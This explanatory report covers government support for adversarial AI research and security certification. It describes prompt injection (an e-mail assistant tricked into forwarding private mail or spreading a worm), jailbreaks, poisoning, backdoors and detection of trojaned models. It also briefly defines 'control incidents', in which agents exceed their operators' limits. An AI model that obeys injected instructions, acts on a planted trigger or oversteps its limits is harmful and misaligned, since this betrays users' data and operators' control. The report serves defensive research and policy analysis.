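# Government support for adversarial AI research and security certification of AI systems

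## What is AI security, and what would a certificate of it say?

AI security is the protection of an AI system, including its data, model, software and tools, against deliberate attacks. In adversarial AI research, researchers attack AI systems to find weaknesses, measure how well the systems resist, and build defences. Governments fund this research and also write or commission standards for AI security. Where a standard exists, an independent body can in principle examine a system and certify that it meets the requirements. The research limits what a certificate can claim, because an assessor cannot honestly vouch for resistance that nobody knows how to measure.

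The words "on purpose" exclude ordinary mistakes by AI systems, as well as cases in which an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) oversteps its orders with no attacker involved. In October 2026, three US agencies named the second kind of event a "control incident": the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines it as an incident in which an agent breaks its operator's limits through significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the system is the target of a cybersecurity incident but the source of a control incident. If an attacker's hidden instructions or planted backdoor produced the action, the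 agencies count it as instructed and treat the matter as security. The two kinds of incident can overlap in practice, since a runaway agent may break into somebody else's computers.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. The rule covers official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI system" in a recent NIST document is therefore what NIST called an AI system a year earlier, and the term does not imply that it is smarter than people. The NIST centre that tests advanced AI began as the AI Safety Institute and had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by the time FedScoop published *NIST AI center looks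 for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Why a learned model is open to new kinds of attack

A security flaw in ordinary software usually sits somewhere in the code a programmer wrote, where a programmer can find it, correct it and send out a patch. A learned model gets its rules from a training procedure, which adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit a large number of examples. These parameters may number in the billions. If the model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a programmer can't fix the error by correcting a line of code, because no line defines a stop sign.

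*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on the subject, traces the new attacks to this statistical, data-based nature of AI. Because a model's behaviour comes from its data, someone who slips examples into the training set can change that behaviour without touching the code. The model may also rely on patterns that people do not perceive, so a change no human would notice can flip its answer. Neural networks also tend to memorise some of their training data, which an outsider may be able to extract with ordinary questions.

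Language models are also vulnerable because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any document the system opens as one stream of words. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but current language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

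An AI system is also open to ordinary hacking, since it is software running on servers and its administrators have passwords that someone can steal. NIST's taxonomy leaves those attacks to traditional cybersecurity, though a buyer will care about both kinds. Security against AI-specific attacks is hard to certify because proofs are lacking. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and the next attack may defeat them.

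### Threat models and the NIST taxonomy

We can judge whether a system is secure only after describing the attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget. Robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended under attack, and it is always relative to a threat model, even when sales material doesn't state one.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the NIST taxonomy. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results (a violation of integrity) or obtain private information. With generative AI, another goal is misuse, which means getting the system to do something its owner has tried to prevent. The attacker may have access to the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the documents the system will read, or may only be able to submit queries, as any customer can. A white-box attacker knows everything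 about the model, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere in between.

Testers use white-box attacks to find out how a system performs in the worst case. Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can build a substitute model, work out an attack on it, and often use the same attack on the real target. Test results also depend on how many queries the attacker is allowed. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, so a laboratory that stops after 100 queries and one that allows 10,000 could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and both would be correct. Vassilev and colleagues also want developers to test every proposed defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of that defence.

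NIST keeps revising the taxonomy. It published one version in January 2024. The current final edition, published in March 2025, has a restructured part on generative AI and an index of attacks. The newest edition, SP 2400-102, is a draft with the same title, which Hamin (2026) wrote with Vassilev, Oprea and two others. NIST released it on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December.

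The draft differs from the 2025 edition mainly in its attention to agents. The 2025 edition divides its subject into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI. It gives the security of agents a two-paragraph section and describes research on the topic as still in its early stages. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them, and indexes these attacks separately. Both versions are organised by the type of learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Since comments may still change the draft, the 2025 edition remains the settled reference for the classes of attack.

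### The main classes of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input but not the model itself. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to make a vision system misread them, and have printed glasses frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to the input push its score towards the wrong answer, and one who can only query the model can estimate much the same thing from its outputs.

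Criminals do not always use the mathematically strongest attack. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by simply cropping, masking or blurring images. Anyone designing a test has to decide whether to cover the strongest attack or the most likely one, because good results against the strongest do not guarantee good results against the most likely.

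Poisoning takes place during training. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from the people it talked to. Within 24 hours users had taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it down. Today's language models learn from text that developers collect from the web, and a dataset's publisher may distribute only a list of web addresses where the content can be found. An attacker can buy some of the domains on that list and replace the content before the next developer downloads it.

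A backdoor is a form of the same attack in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. A language model with a backdoor could refuse every dangerous request in a test but comply once the phrase appears. An assessor could easily miss the backdoor because they have no reason to type that phrase. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors can survive both a buyer's own further training and additional safety training.

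Other attackers try to extract information. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who establishes that a certain person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. Attackers can sometimes recover the data itself. In studies that the taxonomy cites, some language models output information such as e-mail addresses at rates above 8%, although they often attached it to the wrong person. Attackers can also extract the developer's instructions, and for some combinations of model and dataset, a short fixed list of questions recovered more than 60% of them. Attackers can also copy the model by inferring its parameters or architecture from its answers. They may want the copy only to study it and prepare a white-box attack on the original.

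Prompt injection is the attack that most concerns people who build agents. The attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, and the system follows them. For example, a stranger sends an e-mail containing hidden instructions, and when the user asks an e-mail assistant to summarize the morning's mail, the assistant forwards private correspondence to the stranger. The instructions might also tell the assistant to send the malicious message to everyone in the address book, which turns the message into a worm.

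The press and CAISI also use the term agent hijacking. NIST calls it *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the system directly and the user is often the victim. When users themselves try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, NIST calls it a direct prompting attack, of which the "jailbreak" is the best-known kind. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not fully protect against prompt injection, and suggest that designers assume it can happen and limit what the model can do if it does. If that advice is right, an assessor has to examine the whole system, including its permissions, since the same model is much less dangerous in an assistant that cannot send email.

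### From a standard to a certificate

A certificate is the last step in a process involving several parties. The process starts with a standard, a published set of requirements or methods agreed by a recognised body. One example is ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI. A test method then specifies how to check a requirement, which the requirement itself leaves open. For a hypothetical requirement that "the supplier shall protect the system against prompt injection", the test method would specify which attacks to try, how often to try them, and how many can succeed without the system failing the test.

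Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The developer, a customer or an outsider can carry it out. Certification is the narrower term for a third party's written statement that the requirements were met, within a stated scope and period. Under European law, a product that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law behind that standard. A notified body is an assessor that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments required by law.

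Someone must also check the assessors. Accreditation is official recognition by a separate organisation, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, that a laboratory or certification body is competent to do particular kinds of work. Accreditation for testing encryption modules, for example, is very little evidence that a laboratory can assess a chatbot.

After issuing a certificate, the certifier carries out surveillance, returning at intervals to repeat some of the checks, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. This may be the most important stage for AI, because an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, and new attacks or improvements in the model can make it out of date. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

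Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers one version of a product. An organisation's certificate, such as one under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, covers how a company manages its risks, and a well-managed company can still sell a vulnerable product.

Certificates for people attest to knowledge or experience. Poireault (2026) reports in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* that ISC2, the non-profit that runs the CISSP qualification for security professionals, is preparing one for AI security. ISC2 is seeking 3,000 volunteers for a trial exam in December 2026, and candidates for the finished certificate will normally need four years of relevant work. The certificate may help employers when hiring, but it does not certify any system the holder later builds.

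Researchers also use the word "certified" in a sense that causes confusion. A model has "certified robustness" on an input when there is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a stated range can change the model's output. The guarantee might cover one photograph and all changes to it below a certain size. No certification body is involved, and a model can have certified robustness on many photographs even if no one has assessed the product that contains it.

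### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is fictional, as are the product and the laboratory. It concerns an AI assistant that reads and answers a user's e-mail.

| Field | Entry | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Mail Assistant 4.2, with the language model installed on 1 March 2027; may read, draft and send mail | Version 4.3, a replacement model, or a customer who also connects the assistant to a file store |
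| Requirements | The clauses of a named standard on prompt injection | Poisoned training data, backdoors, theft of the model, ordinary hacking of the servers |
| Threat model | An outsider who can send the user e-mail, knows which defences are in place, cannot see the model's parameters, and has 600 attempts | A dishonest employee, an attacker with a copy of the model, or one with more patience |
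| Test and result | 600 adaptive attacks in English text; 6 made the assistant forward private mail (attack success rate 1%; limit for a pass 2%) | Other languages, instructions inside images, and harm other than forwarded mail |
| Assessor | Example Laboratory, accredited for this test method | The laboratory's opinion on anything else |
| Date of test | 8 to 19 March 2027 | Attacks that somebody invents on 20 March |
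| Validity | 2 April 2027 to 1 April 2028, with a repeat test every three months; void if the model changes | Any assurance after expiry, and new attacks between two repeat tests |

Over twelve days in March 2027, the laboratory found that 6 of 600 prompt injection attempts succeeded against this version with these permissions. The testers wrote in English and knew the defences. A supplier would probably shorten all this to "certified secure against prompt injection".

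The 1% attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and an attacker can make many attempts because e-mails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 messages gets through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker might do better by learning from failures, or worse if the supplier notices the first dozen messages and blocks the sender. The certificate covers neither case because the laboratory didn't test them.

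The expiry date is an administrative choice about how long the issuer will vouch for the result, and the test does not show that the assistant will resist attack for a year. The certificate may become outdated much sooner because it applies only to the version it lists. A supplier that hosts a model on its own servers can replace it overnight without the customer noticing, leaving the certificate to describe a version that is no longer in use.

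## Why would governments pay for research into attacking AI systems?

The economic case for public funding rests on three premises. Knowledge about the weaknesses of AI systems benefits everyone who builds or uses them, so no single firm will pay what that knowledge is worth. Buyers cannot tell how secure a product is, so sellers spend too little on security. Armies and public services face attackers that seldom threaten ordinary commercial customers.

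AI companies already pay people to attack their systems, which seems to weaken the case for government funding. They hire red teams to break a product before somebody else does, and they run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report.

### Knowledge that everyone can use

Suppose a study of a new kind of prompt injection costs $1 million, and its results would save each of ten developers $300,000. The ten would save $3 million in total, but none of them will pay for the study alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it. Economists call the benefits that reach others spillovers. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), primary research typically has large spillovers and upfront fixed costs, which is the standard argument for public research grants.

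Some firms pay anyway. By the same arithmetic, a developer with enough customers to save $2 million on its own will commission the study, and the leading AI developers are few and large. Private organisations also sometimes give general methods away. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI, then a non-profit, and at Google's DeepMind published a way of training models on human preferences, and much of the industry has since built on it.

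Firms will pay for some research into attacking AI systems, but they may underfund work that mainly benefits the public. A red team that spends a month on one product learns mostly about that product, and its employer can fix the flaws without telling anyone. A method for testing every product of that type is worth more to the public but not much more to the employer. The argument for grants is therefore stronger for primary research than for incremental work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* leaves open which mix of the two AI safety will need.

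Governments also have options other than grants. The same work suggests making insurance compulsory for AI developers. If the developers jointly owned the insurer, this would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares the incentives with those in information security, where a government can make firms pay for harm afterwards (liability) or require precautions beforehand (regulation). Both approaches put the cost on the firms. But courts and regulators would still need to know what counts as a reasonable precaution against prompt injection, and someone has to do that research first.

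### Security that buyers cannot see

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two e-mail assistants. One developer spent six months testing its product with attacks and fixing the weaknesses it found, and charges 10% more. Both developers advertise excellent security. The hospital can't tell which product is more secure, so it buys the cheaper one, and the developer that did the testing has less reason to do it again next year.

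Buyers have little information for judging whether an AI system is secure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish results of capability tests but still report few results of responsible-AI tests. The average score on an index of developer transparency fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Good marks on an ordinary safety test don't show how well a model resists attack. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at RAND, the red-teaming firm Irregular and elsewhere, cites World Economic Forum figures in which only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them.

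Buyers do appear to care about security. In a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 62% named security and risk as a main obstacle to using AI agents at full scale, far ahead of any other answer. A seller that could prove its agent was secure should find customers among them. Company red-teaming doesn't supply that proof, because the company chooses what to test and which results to publish. Sellers need a test that outsiders trust. This premise therefore supports public funding for measuring resistance to attack more than for discovering new attacks, although a good test must include some attacks.

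### Attackers with a state behind them

An army that uses image recognition has to expect an enemy to study the system and paint vehicles to fool it, unlike a supermarket that uses image recognition to count the stock on its shelves. Public bodies also hold secrets that foreign intelligence services want, and those services have more money and patience than most criminals.

Gekker and colleagues give rough estimates of how long a company would need to reach levels 3 to 5 on RAND's security scale for AI companies. With private investment, a company can reach level 3, which should stop moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4, which should stop highly sophisticated ones, in two or three years. Level 5 is meant to withstand states with billion-dollar budgets. It would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies, which can provide secure sites,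 counterintelligence and attack tools that private testers don't have. Each further layer of protection also costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company paying for it.

States already target AI companies themselves. A court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The premise therefore depends less on who the customer is than on which attackers a company can afford to resist. The security levels also come from work on the theft of model weights (the model's learned parameters), and a level-5 data centre would not stop an agent from obeying instructions in a malicious e-mail. The premise makes a good case for government help with secure facilities and state-level red-teaming, but a weaker one for grants to study attacks that any criminal could mount.

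### How much research there is already

Estimates of how much of this research exists depend heavily on who counts. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) put adversarial machine learning at under 1% of academic AI research "by some counts". A larger and more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding the last 2026 conference, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

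Most of those papers are not about security. The count includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, together about 1% of all papers accepted over the eight years. Adding the 199 on safeguards brings the share to 1.4%.

Stanford HAI searched papers from six conferences, including the same three, for keywords and found 641 on "security and safety" in 2025, up 23% in a year. These were about 42% of the responsible-AI papers it counted. Responsible AI accounts for roughly 8% of papers at the general conferences, so if security and safety make up a similar share of responsible-AI papers there, they would account for a little over 3% of all papers at those conferences.

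The two methods' counts differ most for the early years. For 2019, the keyword search found 162 papers on security and safety, while the language model found 9 on safety of any kind. The language model probably found so few because its definition, which centres on advanced AI and misalignment, left out most of the older work on fooling image classifiers. Three extra conferences can hardly explain such a gap. Neither count includes the computer security conferences, where many attack papers appear, so both probably understate the total.

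Public spending on this research is harder to measure. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) adds up what US agencies plan to spend on computing research. The president requested $7.8 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $2.8 billion for AI. Agencies report their spending under twelve headings, including one for AI and another for cybersecurity and privacy. AI security appears only as one of several topics under the AI heading, so the totals do not show its share. The totals are also requests, which Congress may change.

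A small share would not prove underinvestment, because nobody knows what the right share is. What researchers study may matter more than the size of the share. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* says the field concentrates on a few kinds of attack, such as adversarial examples, that may not resemble what real attackers do. It also finds that academic, industrial and government researchers all have reasons to chase small gains on performance scores, so government funding does not by itself correct this bias.

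### What experts would spend it on

In a study published in July 2026, Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what the field of AI security should do first. They sent 30 invitations for scoping interviews and held five, which helped produce a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each one. A project's cost-effectiveness was its average importance score divided by the product of its average effort estimate and the number of existing efforts plus one.

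| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub for security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing (hardware that shields data and models in use) | Risk management framework for agents |
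| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information on threats and incidents |
| 7 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of how AI capabilities affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard vocabulary |
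| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

The groundwork for certification does well here. Auditing protocols also scored second for cost-effectiveness, but the published list leaves them out, which moves red-teaming specifications up from third place and standards up from eighth. Low cost counts for a lot in the cost-effectiveness column, where the resource hub comes first despite an importance score of under 9, compared with almost 47 for the top project in the other column.

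Those scores run from −10 to 100 because the study converted the experts' marks to points before averaging them, with a 4 becoming 10 points and a 5 becoming 100. With fourteen voters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by more than six points. The first and tenth projects in the original importance scores were less than twelve points apart, so two such changes could have moved the tenth project to first. The list is a reasonable guide to what informed people take seriously, but the exact ranks mean very little.

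The authors also disclose, at length, their commercial interests. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, assessment and auditing to AI companies and governments, and two of those three are founders with equity. They state that the recommendations on red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, partnerships and standards could expand the market for those services. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method or the conclusions favoured these interests, and the workshop's participants, not the authors, scored importance. Still, the items closest to certification are the ones a red-teaming firm would gain from, and any firm that assessed systems for a living would have much the same conflict.

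An earlier, independent survey and the 2026 study both suggest that some security engineering needs larger and longer funding than an ordinary grant. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate 105 research areas for importance and for what an extra $10 million over two years could achieve. The researchers rated eight areas as very important but out of reach for that sum, including confidential computing and supply chain integrity. In the 2026 study, confidential computing also ranks fourth for importance but near the bottom of the scored priorities for cost-effectiveness. The survey evidence is slight, because each area had only about five assessments.

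### Objections to public money

If a government pays for red-teaming that a developer would have bought anyway, the money mainly benefits the developer. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies can reach security levels 3 and 4 with their own money, so subsidies for those levels would carry this risk. Support for level 5 would carry less of it. Funders can also misjudge which areas are neglected, because companies keep much of their security work private. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". That is the right aim, but the description is not evidence that the research achieves it. Requiring grant holders to publish would help by giving the public results that private red teams rarely share. We cannot tell from the economic argument how much private spending government funding would displace.

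Publishing this research can help criminals, because a paper that describes an attack, perhaps with working code, saves them from having to invent it. With ordinary software, researchers usually answer that the vendor can issue a patch before they publish. That answer is weaker for a learned model, because there may be no reliable way to fix it and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

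Defenders of publication reply that capable attackers do their own research, and that secrecy mainly keeps buyers and other developers ignorant. This argument is convincing when the attacker is an intelligence service, but much less so when it is a teenager copying a prompt from a website. The phishers who got past a commercial detector with simple image edits needed no academic paper, which is weak evidence for publication. But anyone can paste a published prompt injection. The harm from publication is hard to measure because criminals don't disclose where they learned their methods.

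A second, stronger reply is that outsiders can try adaptive attacks on a defence only if its details are public. Researchers can reduce the danger by warning developers first, then publishing the type of attack and its success rate. They can give the working examples only to people who need them, such as test laboratories, though this will make the result harder for other scientists to check. The dispute also applies to company research, but a government can make careful disclosure a condition of its grants.

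Finally, an agency that pays for research can choose its subject. The stated aims of US funding for AI research include "global dominance in AI" and national security, and the contributing agencies range from the Department of War to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Agriculture. A laboratory with a military sponsor may spend years on camouflage against drones while hospitals still need help with prompt injection. Civilian funders can set a broader agenda in public. The NSF requested an April 2026 meeting on research priorities. The meeting's agenda, the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists two days of open sessions with speakers from universities, NIST, the military research agency DARPA and companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

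Classifying the research is the more serious risk for certification. An agency can use a classified attack to protect its own systems or break into someone else's, but a standards body cannot put it in a public test method, and a civilian laboratory cannot test for an attack it doesn't know about. Classified research also loses most of the spillovers that justified public funding. It has to be justified by the needs of the military and other public users instead, and it does little for civilian buyers such as hospitals.

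## What have government research programmes paid for, and what came of it?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on fooling machine learning called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). It told the research teams to work only with already published attacks, and it excluded classified attacks, military systems and military data. Other laboratories could therefore use whatever GARD produced.

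### GARD: defences against deception

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described growing pessimism in the field. Researchers kept publishing defences that others then broke, and some theoretical work suggested that attacks on neural networks might be inevitable. The best defence then available was adversarial training, in which developers train a model to give the right answers to inputs altered to fool it. It was slow and protected the model only against the kind of alteration the developers had chosen in advance.

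DARPA wanted its GARD programme to produce a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and a realistic way to test those defences. It planned 48 months of work from December 2019 and did not fix the size of the awards in advance. The programme covered evasion and poisoning, in still images plus either sound or video. It excluded theft of data or models and ordinary hacking of servers. Text was optional, and GARD largely predates concern about prompt injection.

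The testing rules were unusually strict for a research programme. A team DARPA chose to build defences could not also build the testbed, and a separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios. At least one scenario in each phase had to use physical objects, such as stickers on a street sign, because a defence that works on image files may not work when a camera records real objects.

DARPA also set numerical targets, based on four measurements of a model's accuracy:

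- N, with no attack and no defence
- P, under attack with no defence
- B, under attack with an existing defence
- M, under attack with the new defence

The first score, (M − P) / (N − P), is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The second, (M − P) / (B − P), divides the accuracy the new defence recovers by the accuracy the old one recovers. Suppose an image classifier is right 90% of the time (N), an attack cuts that to 10% (P), the old defence raises it to 30% (B) and the new one raises it to 50% (M). The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 lost points, a score of 0.5, and the old one recovers 20, so the second score is 2. Each pair in the table gives the thresholds for the first and second scores, and a defence had to exceed both. The defence in this example would pass GARD's first phase and fail the second.

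| Input | Phase 1 (12 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |
| Video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The targets in the last column are very ambitious. A defence that recovers 95% of the lost accuracy against strong attacks would come close to solving the problem. The targets of 100 for sound and video are also odd, because meeting them would depend as much on how bad the old defence was as on how good the new one is. The second score is the first score divided by the share of lost accuracy that the old defence recovers. Even a perfect defence gets only 1 on the first score, so it can exceed 100 on the second only if the old defence recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy.

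Both scores also depend on the attack. If the attack is weak, almost any defence will recover the little accuracy that was lost. DARPA warned of a similar problem with one of its secondary measures, which teams could game by pairing a weak attack with a weak defence. It asked teams to report the spread of scores across many samples instead of a single average. It also asked how much computation each defence needed, because a defence that takes a minute to recognise a street sign is too slow for a car.

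A more serious limitation was that DARPA put inventing new attacks out of scope for the teams. The testing team could add attacks as other researchers published them and adapt them to each scenario, and in the third phase the attacker was to have full knowledge of the model. But defeating a new defence often takes a new attack. A good GARD score therefore showed that a defence held up against a strong library of known attacks, which is a weaker test than the adaptive attacks Vassilev and colleagues insist on.

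GARD mainly produced tools for testing defences. DARPA's programme page, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, lists a testbed, a toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials. The contributors were Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. When DARPA (2021) released the tools, it explained that the testbed, Armory, lets researchers run their defence against known attacks, change the scenario and run it again. The dataset, APRICOT, contains over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, each designed to confuse object-detection software. Laboratories can use it to test defences against physical attacks without printing and photographing their own patches.

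Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library covering evasion, poisoning, the copying of models and the extraction of private data. IBM had created ART before the GARD programme. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper, who managed GARD, said only that the programme "made it better".

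There is less evidence of results from the defences themselves. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted DARPA's Matt Turek as saying that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and digital noise, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). A state-of-the-art defence can still recover far less than 95% of the lost accuracy, so Turek's description doesn't show whether the teams met their targets.

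The software outlived the programme because the CDAO needed it for JATIC, its project to build tools for testing military AI. According to Two Six Labs' *Open source strategy*, its developers copied GARD's Armory in 2023, changed it radically for JATIC and then made the new version the official one. The documentation for the successor, *Armory-library*, stated that development of the original would stop and that its repository would be archived in 2024. IBM also adapted ART for JATIC. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes a "hardened" extension that IBM and JATIC made for military uses such as drones and surveillance.

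### TrojAI: the search for backdoors

GARD mostly concerned attackers who alter a model's inputs. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2019 to deal with attackers who tamper with the model itself before its user receives it. An agency that obtains a trained model from somebody else wants to know whether the model contains a backdoor, or trojan. The agency usually has the model and perhaps a few ordinary examples, but not the trigger that activates the backdoor.

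Inspectors look for backdoors in two main ways. In trigger inversion, they search for a small alteration that pushes many inputs towards the same wrong answer. If a tiny yellow square makes a model read every road sign as a speed limit sign, somebody may have planted a backdoor. This method can raise false alarms because clean models sometimes have such weak spots too. In weight analysis, inspectors train a second program on the parameters of many clean and many backdoored models, hoping it learns to tell them apart. The program can fail on a model built differently from those in its training set.

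The programme tested both in a series of competitions. For the first round, NIST released 1,000 image classifiers, half of which contained a planted trigger. Teams developed their detectors on these models and submitted the software, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. Later rounds moved on to object detectors and language models. Keeping the test models hidden matters because a team that knows the answers can tune its detector to them without noticing.

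Detection rates from such a contest can mislead buyers, because the share of flagged models that really have backdoors depends on how common backdoors are. A detector might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. In a contest where half the models have backdoors, 90% of the models it flags would be backdoored. In a market where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 1% would be, and a buyer who relied on the detector would reject more than 100 good models for every bad one. Nobody knows what share of models on the market have backdoors, so it is unclear which case is closer to reality.

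The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how IARPA's teams shifted in the programme's later stages from pure detection towards mitigation, which means making a backdoor harmless whether or not anyone has found it. For example, a buyer might retrain every model it acquires and then check that it still works. The buyer then doesn't have to determine with confidence whether a model has a backdoor, but some backdoors survive further training. The report also stresses using several defences, so that one can fail without exposing the system.

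The programme's most durable products are its benchmark datasets. The final report calls them a standard in AI safety research, but its writers include the research teams, testers and government managers, who all had a stake in the programme's reputation. The report also acknowledges that detecting and mitigating backdoors remain hard enough that the work has to continue. Even after a multi-year programme, an assessor still can't honestly certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor.

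### A university centre

A year earlier, the National Science Foundation had announced $10 million over five years for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Penn State with Stanford, Berkeley, San Diego, Virginia and Wisconsin–Madison as partners (NSF, 2018). The grant averages about $330,000 a year for each of the six universities. But it was the largest of more than 225 new cybersecurity projects worth $78.2 million in total, and the others averaged roughly $300,000 each for their whole duration.

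The centre's researchers set out to defend trained models against altered inputs, find rigorous measures of how robust a model and its training data are, and study how people might abuse generative models. They chose this last subject in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. Patrick McDaniel, who led the centre, hoped to develop the theory and practice needed for "rigorous and meaningful guarantees" before machine learning was widely used in critical systems.

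Machine learning spread faster than the guarantees did, and in 2025, well after the five-year grant ended, Vassilev and colleagues found that the proofs were still missing. One centre can hardly be blamed for that, and a grant of this kind isn't meant to deliver a finished product. NSF announced no numerical targets and no common test that the six universities had to use. The researchers were free to follow the most interesting question, which normally produces papers and doctoral students.

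### SABER: attacks on military systems

GARD excluded military systems, but DARPA's more recent SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) focuses almost entirely on them. It pays for a red team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems in near-operational conditions. The team can combine attacks on the model with physical deception, hacking and electronic warfare, as a real enemy would.

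This should show the armed forces their own weaknesses much better than photographs of printed patches can. In the laboratory, a drone's vision model may recognise a vehicle painted to fool it, but the model may fail when somebody also jams the drone's radio link. The civilian benefit is less certain, because a report on how to defeat a particular drone will normally stay secret and only the general methods and tools could reach the public.

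### AI Forge: companies, universities and the state

AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched in June 2026 with the NIST centre then called CAISI, goes back to open research but organises it in a new way. NSF describes it as a joint programme to make AI systems understandable, keep them under control, and make them robust against attack. The agencies began with a workshop in January 2026, which produced a list of 15 research challenges. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed there on the problems they most wanted solved.

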